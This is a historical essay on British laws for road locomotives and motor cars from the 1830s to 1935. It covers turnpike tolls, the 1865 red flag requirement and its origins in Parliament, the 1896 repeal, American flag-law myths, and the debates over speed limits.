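Better roads would have helped steam carriages. Telford and other engineers who examined one of Dance's carriages around 1833 thought that a service between London and Birmingham could outrun horses, but they wanted a more powerful engine and, ideally, a specially prepared strip of road (Ptak, 2018). Such a strip would have required a large investment in track, which was also the main expense of a railway.

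Evidence from other routes also weakens the claim against the tolls. T. R. Nicholson found in *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982) that punitive rates existed around 1831 but became less of a problem within a few years. Evans, who reports this finding, adds that many major routes had no toll problem. In London, Walter Hancock ran steam buses between 1833 and 1840. According to Local Transport History's *The Steam Bus 1833-1923*, his 22-seat *Automaton* made more than 700 journeys in and around the city and carried over 12,000 people, about 17 per trip. If tolls had been the only obstacle, other companies would probably have copied him, but no lasting industry followed.

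Defenders of the toll explanation can reply that a few years of hostile tolls were enough to defeat the steam carriage. Gurney's patent ran for fourteen years from 1825, so each year of delay used up part of his monopoly, and investors who saw Parliament allow one set of hostile tolls had reason to fear another. Railways were meanwhile taking the market, and steam carriages might have won a share if they had started five years earlier.

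Railways also met local hostility. In December 1830 landowners at Towcester in Northamptonshire passed resolutions against the proposed line from London to Birmingham, arguing among other things that numerous coaches already made the journey at ten miles an hour. Parliament authorised the line anyway, and the railway company owned its track, while steam carriage operators still had to use roads that other people controlled. Once trains were running, horse coaches could not compete either. When the railway reached Gloucester from Cheltenham in 1840, the contractor who rented the tolls gave up his lease, and by 1849 the tolls were worth only £490 a year. Turnock doubts that friendlier trusts could have brought steam onto the roads.

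The tolls probably helped ruin Gurney, but they are a much weaker explanation for why steam carriages failed everywhere, including on roads where they paid no toll.

### Coal, traction engines and the Act of 1861

Tolls had a clearer effect on heavy haulage, which became the main use of steam on roads after the 1850s. In July 1861 the Earl of Caithness asked the Lords to pass a bill regulating tolls on road engines. He described an experiment in which a Manchester man had hauled coal about seven miles through two turnpikes, and Hansard records his figures per ton.

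| Cost per ton | Steam | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage | 2s | 3s 6d |
| Tolls | 4s | 3½d |
| Total | 6s | 3s 9½d |

Steam was 43 per cent cheaper than horses before tolls but 58 per cent more expensive after them, because it paid nearly fourteen times the horse toll. The two would have cost the same if steam had paid 1s 9½d a ton, about six times the horse toll. Trustees could therefore have charged engines several times the normal rate for damage to the road without driving them away.

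Caithness was an advocate of road steam engines and drove them himself. He did not name the experimenter or give the year. He cited letters from engineering firms that used road engines to move boilers and machinery. His haulage costs may well leave out the engine's purchase price or its repairs, and repair costs had made Dance's venture fail. But the tolls were on public record, and the government's spokesman, Earl Granville, agreed that some of them were prohibitive.

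Other peers raised doubts that had little to do with trade. The Earl of Eglinton feared that horses would take fright and saw no public demand for the measure. Lord Redesdale wanted a definition of "locomotive" and a weight limit on bridges, and suggested higher tolls. The bill already let the Home Secretary prohibit engines that endangered the public, and the Lords gave it a second reading.

According to the preamble to the Locomotive Act 1861, many local Acts set no toll for locomotives, so trusts could not charge an engine however much damage it did, while others set tolls that kept engines off the road. Parliament replaced both with a national maximum. For every two tons of an engine's weight, or part of two tons, a trust could charge as much as it did for one horse pulling a waggon. For each waggon behind the engine, it could charge up to the toll for two horses on every pair of wheels.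 The Act repealed the different steam tolls in local Acts, except on private roads and bridges and on one group of roads with its own statute.

Under this scale, a ten-ton engine with two four-wheeled waggons paid the same toll as thirteen horses, five for the engine and four for each waggon. The 1831 committee had estimated that a horse could draw between one and two tons on an ordinary road. A haulier therefore had to load at least six and a half tons onto each waggon to pay no more per ton than a carter whose horse pulled one ton. The charge was heavy, but far closer to the horse rate than the tolls Caithness had described.

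The scale also kept a fault that the committee had pointed out thirty years earlier. It charged the engine by weight but the waggons by the wheel, so a haulier who spread the same load over eight wheels instead of four paid twice the waggon toll, even though this damaged the road less.

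## The red flag law, 1861 to 1896

In 1861 Parliament lowered the tolls on steam engines but also let the Home Secretary restrict their use. Under section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*, he could ban any type of engine that wore out the highways too fast or was "dangerous or inconvenient to the Public", and he could keep all engines out of a particular district. According to Hansard, the Earl of Caithness had presented this power to the Lords as the answer to fears of accidents. The Act also limited engines to ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, and required a crew of at least two.

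Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in April 1865 how he had used the power. Residents of several districts had complained, with the support of their magistrates, and Grey had asked the county chief constables to check the facts. In several places he allowed engines on the roads only at night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning, but he never banned them outright. According to Hansard, he mentioned fatal accidents without giving a number and said the orders had pleased local people. He also thought that farmers and engine owners had a reasonable grievance, because a ploughing engine had to travel constantly from one farm to the next.

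Night orders addressed the main danger, since an engine was less likely to frighten a horse when few horses were out. Caithness, however, thought accidents more likely at night, according to Hansard. The orders also made farm work very difficult. Lord Kinnaird, a Scottish peer who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords that it was exceedingly hard to get a machine into a field in the dark. He said the police in Kent had warned that they would enforce a fine if an engine even crossed a turnpike road in the daytime.

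### Edward Holland's bargain

On 9 March 1865 three MPs, Edward Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay, brought in a bill to regulate locomotives on roads "for agricultural and other purposes", as Hansard lists it. The bill took away the Home Secretary's power and so ended his night orders. In exchange, Holland offered fixed rules that required a third crew member to walk ahead of the engine and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The Earl of Hardwicke, who presented the bill to the Lords, said that people had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that they had almost stopped the use of a valuable machine.

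The restrictions in the "Red Flag Act" therefore began as an offer from people who wanted more engines on the roads. The bill helped farmers in districts with a night order, who could now move their engines by day, but it hurt owners in districts without such an order, who now needed another man and had to go more slowly.

| | 1861 Act | 1865 Act | 1878 Act | 1896 Act, light vehicles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
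| Speed limit, country and town (mph) | 10 and 5 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 14, cut to 12 by regulation |
| Minimum crew | 2 | 3 | 3 | No special rule |
| Person walking ahead | None | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | At least 20 yards ahead, with no flag under national law | None |
| Who could add restrictions | Home Secretary | Town authorities | County authorities, by by-law | Local Government Board |

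The walking attendant depended on the low speed limit, because nobody can walk in front of an engine doing ten miles an hour. The low limit also gave oncoming drivers more time to react to the warning. If a carriage trotting at eight miles an hour met an engine coming the other way at four, the driver would pass the attendant sixty yards from the engine and reach the engine about ten seconds later. If the engine were doing ten miles an hour, he would have less than seven seconds to calm his horse or turn aside.

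The extra labour cost engine owners something, though less than the speed limits suggest. Supporters of looser rules said in 1871 that engines would probably do only five or six miles an hour on country roads even if the law allowed eight. Covering ten miles took four hours of paid labour with a crew of two at five miles an hour, and seven and a half with a crew of three at four miles an hour. The third crew member was often a boy on low wages, and heavy horse-drawn vans went at three or four miles an hour anyway. The limit was a bigger handicap in towns, where it held engines to roughly half the pace of a cart. The radical MP Acton Smee Ayrton thought this made no sense in London, since a slower engine would block the street for longer, and suggested that ten miles an hour might be better than two.

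### The votes on sixty yards

The Commons went through the bill in detail on 26 April. Holland's text required the attendant to be "not less than" sixty yards ahead of the engine. Holland moved to add the words "on foot", so that the attendant could not do the job from a seat on the engine. An MP named Fellowes wanted 100 yards. Sir William Miles replied that the driver would often be unable to see a man so far away, and Sir John Shelley said that the attendant might as well be in the next parish. John Hardy disagreed with them, saying that a carriage moving fast in a narrow lane could reach the engine before anyone saw it.

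Shelley proposed to change "not less" to "not more", and won by 90 votes to 32. Fellowes's proposal for 100 yards then lost by 73 to 35. The two votes produced an odd rule under which the attendant had to walk ahead but could be anywhere from one yard to sixty in front. Joseph Henley joked that the men would need a string round their wrists to keep them within the distance.

MPs disagreed about the danger as well. Wykeham Martin produced a certificate from the authorities of Rochester and Chatham that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. The evidence was useful, but Rochester had an interest in the matter because Thomas Aveling's engine works were there. Martin added that horses were more likely to be frightened by a train crossing a bridge overhead, and Colonel Sykes thought that roadside heaps of stones alarmed them more. Fellowes tried to ban engines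 from roads less than twenty feet wide, but failed after Miles pointed out that this would shut them out of Devon and Somerset.

The bill's last stage in the Commons was its third reading on 15 May. Greenwood, who had already spoken up for the ratepayers who would have to mend the roads, moved to postpone it for six months, the customary way of killing a bill. He said he had watched an engine at work in his own neighbourhood and was sure it was useless. Hansard shows that his motion failed and the bill went to the Lords.

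### When the flag appeared

Nobody mentioned a flag in these debates. When the Lords gave the bill its second reading on 26 May, Hardwicke went through the rules one by one: the crew of three, the man in front, the ban on whistles, the lamps and the speed limits. The Earl of Carnarvon, a Conservative who attacked the bill as too lax and had every reason to describe its precautions accurately, said the man in front would signal "with his hand". He complained that under the Commons wording the man might be only five or ten yards ahead, far too close to prevent anything.

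The Lords sent the bill to a select committee, and Kinnaird objected to its proposed members. He said that most of them had already spoken or privately declared against the bill, and that the aim was to defeat it "by a side-wind". According to Hansard, Carnarvon denied packing the committee, although he called the bill a dangerous measure. He accepted the names that Kinnaird wanted to add, and the final committee included both sides. Carnarvon and Viscount Melville thought the bill too weak, while Caithness and Kinnaird, who sat under his other title of Lord Rossie, both used engines.

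The committee worked fast. The Lords had appointed most of its members by 13 June. According to Hansard, the Earl of Malmesbury complained when he was added on the evening of the 15th that the committee had been sitting all day and had perhaps finished, and it reported the next day. The bill became law on 5 July.

By then the rule had changed in two ways. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the text from the published statutes, which had the attendant walk "not less than" sixty yards ahead and carry "a Red Flag constantly displayed". The sixty yards reversed the Commons vote and restored Holland's original distance. The flag, which a driver could see from a long way off, replaced a hand signal. Both changes met Carnarvon's objections, and he sat on the committee, so the flag most likely came from there, though another peer could have proposed it at a later stage.

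Either way, the flag was practical at sixty yards. Miles had argued that an engine driver could easily lose sight of his attendant, and the attendant also had to signal to the driver when to stop. A bright cloth made the attendant visible from both directions.

### The claim that railways wanted it

Some opponents of the Act thought it too strict and others thought it too weak, but none of them mentioned a railway company as its sponsor. The claim that railways and coach owners lobbied for it is much easier to find in modern writing. One source that recent accounts cite is A. J. Smith's 1999 book *Privatized Infrastructure*. The 2025 *Times* column repeats the claim.

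The parliamentary record gives it very little support. The bill's sponsors spoke on behalf of farming. Its supporters in both Houses included owners of engines, and its critics talked about horses, narrow lanes, weak bridges and the rates. Caithness mentioned railways, but only as evidence that horses could get used to steam, since trains ran for fifty or sixty miles beside ordinary roads without frightening them.

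The lack of anyone speaking for coach or railway owners in 1865 is weak evidence, but MPs had defended incumbents openly in other debates. In 1832, MPs argued for taxing steam carriages in the name of coach owners and farmers. In 1896 an Irish MP, Dr Tanner, opposed motor cars on behalf of London cabmen. If coach or railway owners had wanted the Act of 1865, we might expect someone to have defended their property in the same way. By then, railways had taken most of the long-distance coach trade, and coach owners had more to fear from new branch lines than from ploughing engines.

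Railways had some reason to welcome traction engines too. The Earl of Dunmore told the Lords in 1871 that coal owners sometimes turned down contracts because the railways could not supply enough trucks, and that one had lost an order for 30,000 tons for want of traction engines. According to Hansard, he also thought road steamers could serve places where a branch line would never pay. Engines that hauled goods to a station brought the railway business. Haulage all the way by road was a threat, but at four miles an hour it could rarely compete over long distances. A railway director might still have liked the speed limit for that reason.

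Private lobbying is harder to rule out. Railway directors sat in both Houses, and the committee that probably added the flag met behind closed doors. When the Lords discussed the 1861 bill, Earl Granville complained that the public could not attend such committees. The Canal & River Trust's archive catalogue *Regent's Canal and Dock Company* lists a stamped copy of the 1865 Act among papers the company kept for information, so at least one transport company followed the subject. But canal companies owned bridges that engines might cross, and would have needed to know the law whether or not they supported it.

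Better evidence points to another group, landowners who kept horses. Kinnaird said that one peer had threatened to take the farm from any tenant who used an engine near a road. MPs spoke of the spirited hunting horses around Leamington and Warwick, and Carnarvon imagined one of "those monsters" puffing smoke into the face of such a horse. These men had a private interest in quiet roads, but for sport and safety more than trade. They are hard to place in Yandle's scheme because they did not profit from a rival's loss. They preferred the roads as they were, and some could impose that preference on their tenants.

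### Thirteen years of trying to drop the flag

The Act of 1865 was temporary, and Parliament renewed it from year to year, which gave engine owners regular chances to challenge it. Dunmore's bill of 1871 would have removed the man with the flag, cut the crew to two, and raised the speed limits to eight miles an hour in the country and four in towns.

Dunmore's main argument against the flag was that the man who carried it was "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed an engine quietly. The Earl of Morley, who wanted a closer look at the bill, agreed on this point. Dunmore added that the slow pace made engines noisier, because they raised more steam than they could use and had to let it off. Captain Tyler, an officer of the Board of Trade, had written a report that generally favoured the bill, with some added safeguards. The Lords referred the bill to a select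 committee, and the old law stayed in force.

Bills with the same title came before the Commons in 1872, 1873 and 1874, according to an index in Hansard. The most ambitious was the one Charles Edward Cawley, MP for Salford, argued for in April 1873. It would have freed engines from licensing if they gave off no smoke and their steam made no noise, while owners of other engines would have needed a licence from a local authority. The bill directly addressed the smoke and noise that alarmed horses, and it would have rewarded manufacturers for building quieter engines, whereas the Act of 1865 required an attendant even for a silent one.

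Cawley's critics were mostly worried about speed and the cost of roads. Henry Bruce, by then the Home Secretary, objected that an engine could go through a village at eight miles an hour where children played in the street. He also pointed out that a turnpike trust could charge for damage done by an engine, but a parish with an ordinary highway could not. Another MP, Bromley Davenport, described an engine that had broken through the surface about every fifty yards for eight miles and left a repair bill of £100. The government offered an inquiry, and Cawley withdrew his bill, as Hansard records.

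The resulting select committee reported in July 1873. *Locomotives on Roads*, a description of the report by the bookseller Elton Engineering Books, lists many of the witnesses, including Aveling, the engine maker David Greig and two owners of large fleets of farm engines. John Scott Russell, whose steam coach had exploded near Paisley 39 years earlier, also gave evidence. The committee recommended ending the flag requirement, raising speed limits and giving manufacturers more freedom. The bookseller concludes that Parliament accepted none of this, but Parliament did drop the national flag rule five years later.

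In June 1877, when Colonel Chaplin tried again with a bill based on the committee's report, one opposing MP made the fair point that 12 of the 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting road engines. He said the House should remember this, but did not say it made them wrong. The evidence that the flag frightened horses therefore came largely from people who wanted to be rid of it. A horse may well shy at a strip of red cloth, but nobody reported a trial with and without one. Another speaker defended the flag by saying that the man carrying it did not wave it as horses went by.

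The same debate, in Hansard, gives some idea of how the rule worked in practice. One MP had heard that the flag was often just a coloured rag on a small stick. Chaplin's bill would have replaced it with a red band on the attendant's hat, bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters, which the same MP thought ridiculous. Another MP suggested, less seriously, that engines carry two of the dummy grey horses that stood outside harness makers' shops.

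The Act had not stopped the spread of traction engines. Chaplin said manufacturers all agreed that use had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. In Kent, where police had once threatened fines for crossing a road, an MP who knew the county said engines were nearly as common as carriers' carts. In Warwickshire they were still scarce. Both counties had the same law, so the difference must have had another cause, such as the kind of farming or the state of the roads.

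By then the strongest complaint was about money. One MP knew a road whose upkeep had risen from £23 a mile to £119 after an engine started using it, and another whose cost had risen from £35 to between £300 and £400. He had probably picked striking cases, and other members insisted that broad engine wheels improved a road by rolling it flat. But the turnpike trusts were closing, and there was no other way to charge engines for using the roads. The minister responsible, the President of the Local Government Board, said he had a bill ready but needed to reform the highway authorities first, and Chaplin withdrew.

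The Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act of 1878 dropped the flag from national law and let the attendant walk twenty yards ahead instead of sixty, but kept the speed limits. It also let road authorities recover the cost of exceptional road damage from whoever had caused it, a far better remedy for such damage than an attendant on foot. County authorities could pass by-laws on engines and charge up to £10 a year for a licence.

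This local power brought the flag back in some places. Several counties went beyond what the Act allowed and kept the requirement, and West Sussex wanted a second man with a flag behind the engine. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, responded to such a rule by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. The law did not specify the size of the flag, and the police were furious.

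### Petrol cars under a steam law

Hewetson needed a flag because Parliament's 1865 rules applied to every locomotive propelled by steam "or any other than Animal Power". Nobody in that year's debates discussed another source of power, and the phrase may have been a drafter's precaution against owners who switched to gas or compressed air. It also covered the petrol car, which arrived twenty years later. A two-seat Benz weighing less than a ton needed the same crew of three as a fourteen-ton engine and had to keep to the same walking pace.

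Some of the rules now addressed a danger that petrol cars did not pose. A petrol car had no cylinder taps to blow steam at a horse, and it could stop much more quickly than an engine pulling a train of waggons. It could still frighten a horse, so the duty to stop when a horse's driver raised his hand, which Parliament had imposed in 1865, remained reasonable. The rule requiring a walking attendant was the one that destroyed the car's usefulness.

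By the autumn of 1895 several people were working to change the law. Sir David Salomons, an engineer and baronet, put on a display of cars at Tunbridge Wells that October. He then founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association and spent many hours advising officials on what a new law should contain. Harry Lawson, a company promoter from the bicycle trade, had a more direct interest, because his syndicate bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895 and those rights were worth little while the law limited cars to four miles an hour. Daimler's own history describes a publicity campaign for repeal and a ride that supporters arranged for the Prince of Wales.

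The relaxation of 1896 also had its bootleggers. Lawson wanted a market for his patents and hoped to collect royalties from anyone else who entered it. His interest does not make repeal a mistake, just as a landowner's love of hunting did not make the attendant useless. Lawson was also not the only cause of repeal, since the previous Liberal government had introduced a similar bill before it lost office.

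Henry Chaplin, now President of the Local Government Board, moved the second reading on 30 June 1896. He said that Britain was far behind America and the Continent, especially France, and that he understood foreigners held the chief patents. He also told the House that a man still had to walk twenty yards in front "waving a red flag", but national law had dropped the flag requirement eighteen years earlier. Many later writers have repeated his mistake.

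In the debate, recorded in Hansard, railways finally came up as possible losers. Chaplin said that motor cars might one day compete with light railways and bring down fares, and members laughed. The open opposition came from people with horses. Tanner reported that a cab driver had asked a constable to make sure he voted against "those blessed autos". Daly, an Irish member, feared for horse breeding. Neither Tanner nor Daly forced a vote.

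MPs from the counties had the more serious doubts. The bill first exempted vehicles of up to two tons, and the Lords doubled the limit to four. Henry Hobhouse of Somerset warned that such a vehicle could carry another four or five tons and that ratepayers would have to repair the roads. The final law covered vehicles under three tons unladen. That weight excluded fuel, water and batteries, according to vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*. These vehicles had to carry a lamp at night and a bell or similar device, and in most other respects the law treated them as carriages. The law set a top speed of 14 miles an hour, which the Local Government Board reduced to 12. Parliament raised the limit to 20 in 1903.

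On 14 November, motorists celebrated by tearing a red flag in half and driving from London to Brighton. Heavy engines did not benefit from the change. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* later explained that the Act of 1865 still required them to carry two front lamps, with a penalty of up to £10 for the owner.

### Whether the law held back British cars

The petrol car was eleven years old when Parliament exempted it. By then, Panhard and Peugeot had been selling cars to the public in France since about 1891. Their customers could drive at normal speeds and the makers learned from what broke, while a British maker could not legally test a car on a public road at more than four miles an hour. Edward Butler, a London inventor who designed a petrol tricycle in 1884 and later built it, wrote in 1890 that he had given up developing it because the authorities would not accept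 it on the roads. His letter is the best evidence that the law stopped the development of a particular British vehicle.

MPs believed the damage went wider. Anthony Mundella, a former President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1896 that too much legislation had already handicapped Britain and put it behind in electricity and the telephone. He had seen cars working safely in France and expected a vast industry. His forecast was an opinion, and he offered no figures for what Britain had lost.

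The steam carriage had almost vanished by the 1840s, a quarter of a century before the law sometimes blamed for its disappearance required anyone to walk in front of one. Elton Engineering Books blames "stringent restrictions" for the near absence of steam passenger carriages in 1873, but the tolls of the 1830s, unreliable boilers and the railways all came before those restrictions. The Act may, however, have prevented a revival. Dunmore mentioned successful trials of steam omnibuses in Edinburgh and in Paris, where they ran at ten miles an hour, but in Britain such a service was legal only at walking pace.

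Comparisons with other countries also give little sign that the Act crippled the British motor industry for good. Germany, where Benz and Daimler built the first petrol cars, had no national law like the British one, yet its makers found few buyers at home and did much of their early business in France. By the usual estimates, British factories made about 34,000 motor vehicles in 1913, against about 45,000 in France and 23,000 in Germany, so Britain had overtaken Germany within seventeen years of repeal. American factories made several hundred thousand that year, but the United States had a far larger market and had adopted mass production, and a flag law that ended in 1896 explains little of the difference.

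France had other advantages in the early 1890s. It had long, well-made main roads managed by state engineers, and a French firm held a licence for Daimler's engine and used it early. In Britain, a dense railway network and a large stock of good horses gave rich travellers less reason to buy an unreliable car. After repeal, Lawson's companies spent heavily on patents and made few vehicles, which probably wasted some of the enthusiasm of 1896.

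The law very likely delayed British car making by a few years and discouraged inventors like Butler. Nobody knows how many others there were, because inventors who gave up early left few records. The case that the law did lasting damage is much weaker. The fairest criticism of Parliament is that it let a law written for heavy engines, and tolerable for them, apply to cars for a decade after 1885. It did so because nobody with enough influence had asked for an exception.

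### Flag laws in the United States

American accounts of the flag usually cite Vermont and Pennsylvania. Vermont did pass a flag-style law in 1894. It required the person in charge of a steam-propelled vehicle to send someone "of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile ahead to warn people with horses or livestock, and at night this person had to carry a red light. An eighth of a mile is 220 yards, nearly four times the British distance. The legislature exempted road rollers and repealed the law two years later.

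The Vermont law covered only steam vehicles, so a petrol or electric car could have used the road without an attendant. That made it narrower than the British law, although it required the attendant to be farther ahead. Vermont had hardly any cars in 1894, and the law's obvious target, as in Britain, was the traction engine on its way to a farm. The law is therefore poor evidence that American horse interests tried to stop the automobile.

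The Pennsylvania story is almost certainly false. In the usual version, the state legislature voted unanimously in 1896 to require any motorist who met livestock to stop, take the car apart as quickly as possible and hide the pieces in the bushes, and the governor vetoed the bill. But the state constitution of 1874 provided for regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so there was no regular session in 1896 to pass such a bill. The supposed terms also closely match mock rules that newspapers attributed to a farmers' anti-automobile society in Pennsylvania in the 1900s. Those rules required motorists to send up a rocket every mile at night, and to dismantle the car if a horse refused to pass it. The story probably arose when someone retold these rules as a real bill and added a date.

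## Speed limits and rules for pedestrians

Once light cars no longer needed an attendant walking ahead of them, British law controlled their speed in two ways. A fixed limit, in practice 12 miles an hour, applied from 1896. The offence of furious driving, which set no specific speed, dated from 1835, when nearly all vehicles were horse-drawn.

### A number or a judgement

A driver who exceeds a fixed speed limit breaks the law whether or not anyone else is near, whereas dangerous driving depends on the circumstances. Ten miles an hour may be dangerous in a street full of children, and forty may be harmless on an empty plain. The offence of dangerous driving fits the harm better, but it requires proof afterwards of what the road was like and what a careful driver would have done.

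Cars made furious driving harder to judge. Courts had relied partly on how hard the horse was working, but a car ran as smoothly at one speed as at another, so a constable who thought it was going too fast had little to describe. A numerical speed limit gave him something to measure. Police marked out a furlong, an eighth of a mile, and timed cars over it with a stopwatch. A car takes 22.5 seconds to cover a furlong at 20 miles an hour and 18 seconds at 25, a difference that anyone with a watch can detect.

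Not all police officers wanted a numerical speed limit at first. In 1903 Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the Secretary for Scotland, read the House of Lords a letter from Anson, the chief constable of Staffordshire. Anson said that most officers shared his dislike of limits in miles per hour. He thought that nobody could tell by eye whether a car was doing 18, 20 or 22, and that a limit encouraged hard swearing in court and drew police to places where speed was safe (Hansard, 1903). Three years later, chief constables told a Royal Commission that they wanted to keep the limit. Anson may have overstated his colleagues' agreement, or they may have changed their minds because stopwatches let them time cars.

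Speeding was easier to prove. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars* (1906), a report in the New Zealand magazine Progress, says that British courts dismissed 7 per cent of the 1,245 speeding cases in the year to June 1905, while 12 per cent of all 6,165 motoring prosecutions were dismissed or withdrawn. Hansard records Lord Willoughby de Broke, a hunting peer, telling the Lords in 1909 that without a limit a clever motorist with some luck could spend most of his life driving at 50 or 60 miles an hour and escape punishment, because driving "to the common danger" was so hard to prove.

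### The Act of 1903

By the summer of 1903, motorists were ignoring the 12 mph limit, and people who lived beside main roads wanted it enforced. On 11 June Cathcart Wason, the MP for Orkney and Shetland, moved to cut £100 from the salary of Walter Long, the President of the Local Government Board, for failing to act. Wason believed his own constituency had few cars, if any. He called cars "slaughtering, stinking engines of iniquity" and said that the children of the poor, who had no playground but the street, had to run for their lives.

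Hansard (1903) records that other speakers in the debate were angry about class as well as danger. Harwood, the member for Bolton, had timed a car he was riding in at over 30 miles an hour. He said a motor was the luxury of a few and that it was time to pull up the rich. He suggested allowing cars on the roads only between six in the evening and six in the morning, or making each one carry an instrument that recorded its distance each hour for an official to inspect. Sir Henry Meysey-Thompson had found country doctors, solicitors and businessmen as exasperated as farmers.

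The motor industry had more defenders in that day's debate than the horse trade. Only one speaker, Spear, from Devon, spoke up for a trade that the car threatened. He told MPs who wanted to protect the motor industry that it was damaging another great industry, horse breeding.

Motorists disagreed about whether to accept speed limits. John Scott Montagu, an MP who led a working group on the bill for the Automobile Club (later the Royal Automobile Club), was willing to accept them in dangerous places. He argued that the 12-mile rule made drivers reckless, because a man already breaking the law at 14 miles an hour thought he might as well go much faster. Roger Wallace, the club's chairman, opposed any speed limit and called Montagu a traitor. The club's secretary then worsened the dispute by publicly proposing, without authority, a compromise of 25 miles an hour.

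The Balfour government's bill came close to what Wallace wanted. According to The Spectator, it abolished the general speed limit but kept the existing one in urban districts, and let local authorities set lower limits in particular areas. A first conviction for reckless driving could bring a £20 fine or three months in prison. The bill also required number plates, so that police could trace drivers who did not stop. In *The Motor-Car Bill* (1903), the magazine called the change to the speed limits an immense improvement, since a car at 20 miles an hour could stop in less space than a horse-drawn vehicle at ten.

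On 17 July the Earl of Camperdown asked the Lords to add an absolute limit of 20 miles an hour. He said that magistrates would not have seen the driving they had to judge, that many lanes were too narrow for speed, and that faster cars raised more dust. Another peer thought that 90 per cent of country people wanted a limit, and asked why the House should interfere with their enjoyment of the roads just because many of its members owned cars. Balfour replied that no single limit could suit every road. He said that motorists would treat any legal maximum as a right, and that the police would overlook dangerous driving below it. The Lords rejected Camperdown's proposal by 111 votes to 14.

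The Commons was much less willing to trust motorists. At the bill's second reading, Long accepted a speed limit "in deference to a strong feeling", according to a cable in the Taranaki Daily News (1903), a New Zealand paper. MPs debated the details on 7 August and settled on 20 miles an hour, which the paper reported as a compromise.

Before debating the figure for the speed limit, MPs argued over what would count as reckless driving. Allhusen feared that magistrates would treat a mile or two above the limit as proof of recklessness, while another member feared that no court would convict anyone who stayed below it. Long answered that speeding and reckless driving were separate offences. He accepted one amendment, suggested by Montagu, that required drivers to allow only for traffic they might "reasonably" expect. According to Hansard, an opponent of the stricter wording had complained that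 a stranger could go to gaol because a county would not pay for a half-crown warning post.

The *Motor Car Act 1903* as passed kept both approaches. Section 1 made it an offence to drive recklessly, negligently or dangerously, given the condition of the road and the traffic on it. Section 9 set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, with a fine of up to £10 for a first offence. Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* notes that a court could not convict on one witness's opinion of a car's speed, so police turned to stopwatches. Speeding alone did not put a driver's licence at risk until the third conviction.

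Rural opinion produced the limit, and nothing in the debates suggests that a railway or coaching company was behind it. One peer said that people who wanted to go faster than 20 miles an hour should take the train, but he was retorting to motorists rather than pleading for the railways. MPs knew of injuries only from newspapers and their own neighbourhoods. The limit was poorly matched to the harm. As Balfour had predicted, 20 miles an hour was too fast for a village street and needlessly slow on Salisbury Plain.

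### The Royal Commission of 1906

Parliament had passed the Act for only three years, and in 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission under Lord Selby to advise on what should replace it. The commissioners reported in July 1906. Their main proposal, according to The Spectator (1906), was to abolish the general limit of 20 miles an hour and let local authorities set a signposted limit of 12 in towns and villages and at dangerous corners and steep hills. Heavy cars on hard tyres would be limited to five miles an hour, and the revenue from taxing cars would go to improving roads.

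The evidence showed that the general limit mattered little in most of the country. Drivers often exceeded 20 mph but rarely reached 40 or 50. Police relied largely on the reckless driving clause, and in 46 of 88 counties they did not use the limit at all. Two of the commissioners, London police chief Sir Edward Henry and Local Government Board official Horace Monro, still wanted to keep the limit, according to The Spectator.

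The limit therefore burdened motorists mainly in the counties that chose to enforce it. In 1907 Earl Russell told the Lords that police hid in hedges and ditches beside the most open roads while cars drove through villages as they liked. East Sussex had bought an electric timing device that had paid for itself many times over. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu (formerly Scott Montagu) compared the police to highwaymen. Russell and Montagu were both motorists, but The Spectator had made a similar complaint about traps a year earlier. Police needed a straight, measured stretch of road to time a car, which was easier to find in open country than in a village, so the position of the traps is weak evidence that they only wanted the money.

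In March 1906 William Little stood on London Road in Croydon for about 40 minutes, waving a sheet of newspaper to warn drivers of a speed trap ahead, run by two constables with a stopwatch. The police arrested him for obstruction, but the courts let him off because nobody had shown that the cars he warned were speeding. Motorists had formed the Automobile Association in 1905 to run patrols that warned members of such traps.

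No new law followed the Commission. Montagu himself advised caution, because he doubted that the Commons would pass any bill without a speed limit and expected a new bill to carry heavier penalties, according to Hansard (1907). Lord Allendale answered for the government that the commissioners had disagreed and that the use of cars was still growing. Parliament renewed the temporary Act of 1903 year after year until 1930.

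By 1909 even a critic of motorists admitted that the attempt to enforce the limit of 20 miles an hour had "collapsed altogether". Willoughby de Broke proposed limits of 10 in villages and at dangerous places, 30 in strictly open country and 20 elsewhere. He wanted the Local Government Board to control these limits because he thought county councils were too kind to drivers. He said Warwickshire's council could not have served motorists better if the president of the Royal Automobile Club had been running it.

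One of the Commission's proposals did succeed. In the Budget of 1909 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, taxed petrol at threepence a gallon and raised the duty on powerful cars to pay for better roads, according to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*. The road improvements addressed the dust problem, a major reason people hated cars. The commissioners had found that a car raised little dust at ten miles an hour and far more between ten and twenty.

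### Britain without a general limit, 1930 to 1935

In 1929 a second Royal Commission, on transport, recommended that Parliament abolish the speed limit for cars and motorcycles. According to The Spectator (1929), the commissioners thought it unreasonable to call any particular speed unsafe, and the magazine warned that universal disobedience was bringing the law into contempt. Herbert Morrison, the Labour transport minister, took the advice. He told the Commons that a limit of 30 or 40 miles an hour would imply that such a speed was normally reasonable, when even five could be dangerous on a bad corner. His Road Traffic Act of 1930 abolished the general limit for cars, kept limits for buses and some other vehicles, and relied on prosecuting dangerous drivers.

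The change, which took effect at the start of 1931, is the nearest thing in this history to an experiment on a speed limit.

| Year | Limit for cars | People killed | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 20 mph | 7,305 | – | – |
| 1931 | None | 6,691 | – | – |
| 1932 | None | 6,667 | 3,385 | 1,046 |
| 1933 | None | 7,202 | 3,504 | 1,354 |
| 1934 | None | 7,343 | 3,529 | 1,536 |
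| 1935 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March | 6,521 | – | – |

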